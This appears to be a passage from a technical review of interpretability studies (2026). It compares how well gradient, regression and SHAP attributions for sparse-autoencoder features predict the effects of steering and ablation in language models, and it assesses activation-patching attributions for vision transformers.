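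In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well gradients predict the effects of both interventions in four language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The prediction multiplies the planned change in activity by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, much as edge patching does for connections. The tasks included naming capital cities, adding numbers and completing sentences about who gave what to whom.

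For very small steps, the predictions had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of actual to predicted response was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. This test is close to a check of the arithmetic, since a gradient is by definition the response to a tiny step. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, while people who steer a model usually want a visible change.

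Larger steps are a harder test. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the largest gradient attribution also had the largest steering response per unit of step. Picking a feature at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

| Steering step | Strongest feature ranked first, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 |
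| 2 standard deviations | 27 |
| 5 standard deviations | 19 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 |
| 1 × the feature's maximum activation | 16 |
| 2 × maximum | 10 |
| 5 × maximum | 5 |

The steering direction is the same in every row, so this decline comes from the size of the intervention alone. A transfer test that switches from a mild operator to a harsh one may therefore fail partly because the harsh one moves the network further, even if both remove the same information.

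The gradient predicted the signs of responses more reliably than their rankings. With an intervention of one maximum activation, it still predicted the sign for about 95% or more of the features selected by a statistical screening method. At five times the maximum, the response differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for 65% to 74% of these features.

The gradient predictions also worked for zero-ablation of single features, where the size of the change depends on how active the feature is on each prompt. They had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Their correlation with the size and direction of the effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models.

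The effect of ablating several features together was less predictable. In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about Italy's most widely spoken language. For each of two sets of ten features, the summed gradient predictions implied that zeroing the set would make "Italian" more likely, but doing so made it less likely. This is only an illustration, which the researchers selected afterwards, but it shows the same limit as the fly circuits, where individual effects didn't predict the combined effect.

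Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a simpler, common kind of evidence, a regression of the model's output on a feature's activity across ordinary prompts. When they used the regression to predict the effect of an intervention, the kind of error it made depended on the operator. On Gemma-2-2B, it wrongly predicted little or no effect for 30% of the selected features under zero-ablation, but for under 1% when the feature was set to its task mean. The share for which it predicted the wrong sign rose from 11% to 29%.

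The regression uses only feature values at the last word position. A feature that is inactive there is already at zero, so zeroing it doesn't change the regression's input. Setting the feature to its mean activates it, and the regression then predicts an effect, often in the wrong direction.

The researchers also used each kind of evidence to choose sets of features, then zeroed those features on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or regression in all 28 comparisons. However, the gradient scores were designed for zero-ablation, so the experiment tested them on new prompts but not on a new operator. The interval for their advantage over the screening method included zero, so that advantage was uncertain.

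### Scores for a probe, interventions on the language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested a more indirect use of attributions. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, and computed SHAP scores (Shapley values) for the probe's decisions. They then changed the same features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

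This changes the model as well as the operator, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions act on the language model. The probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when it predicts the next word. A low correlation could therefore come from the operator, the difference between the two models, or the choice of two test words.

Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the steering effects at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network, which are statistically reliable but low. The signed scores did not predict the direction of the effects (−0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero). The linear probe's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

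For the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much better than any of them matched the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they describe GPT-2. All three explain the same probe, so any difference between the probe and GPT-2 affects them all.

The study used both ablation and steering, which could have shown how well the scores transfer between the two. On a random sample of 20 features, SHAP scores for the neural probe correlated at −0.30 with steering effects and 0.19 with ablation effects. With only 20 features, neither value is distinguishable from zero, and the difference may be due to chance. Ablating all 116 features would have given a much clearer comparison.

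Ablation and steering also differ in which features can have an effect. About 87% of feature values are zero on any one sentence, and zeroing those features does nothing, while steering can still switch them on. This skewed an early comparison between SHAP scores computed for each sentence and scores averaged over many sentences. The sentence-level scores predicted the size of ablation effects much better (0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe), but mainly because they reflected which features were active. Among active features, they did no better than the averages (0.20 against 0.29).

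Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that the cause of the change was known. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP scores had an AUROC of 0.79 for identifying the features whose activity had changed. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because the added clause comes at the end of the text, where the probe reads the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence.

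### Swapping activations and scoring with pixels

Attribution methods for image patches can also use an internal operator, in which case the usual pixel tests evaluate them with a different operator. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) run a vision transformer on a blank image and insert the activations from one patch of a real photograph through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. They use the resulting class score as the patch's attribution. By the last of these layers, the patch's activations already contain information from its surroundings, so a patch of fur can carry evidence of the whole cat.

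They scored the maps by replacing pixels with a constant value and by restoring pixels to a blurred image. On three large transformers, the difference between the two resulting curves was 0.31, 0.42 and 0.37 for their method, compared with 0.23, 0.31 and 0.29 for the best competing method on each. On a fourth, a gradient-based method did better (0.36 against 0.33).

The method never deletes or blurs part of a photograph, so these results are better evidence of transfer than a matched test would be. But they are not fully independent, because the blank image resembles the end of the deletion curve, where constant pixels have replaced the whole photograph. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated photograph in place of the blank image would show how much the method gains from that resemblance.
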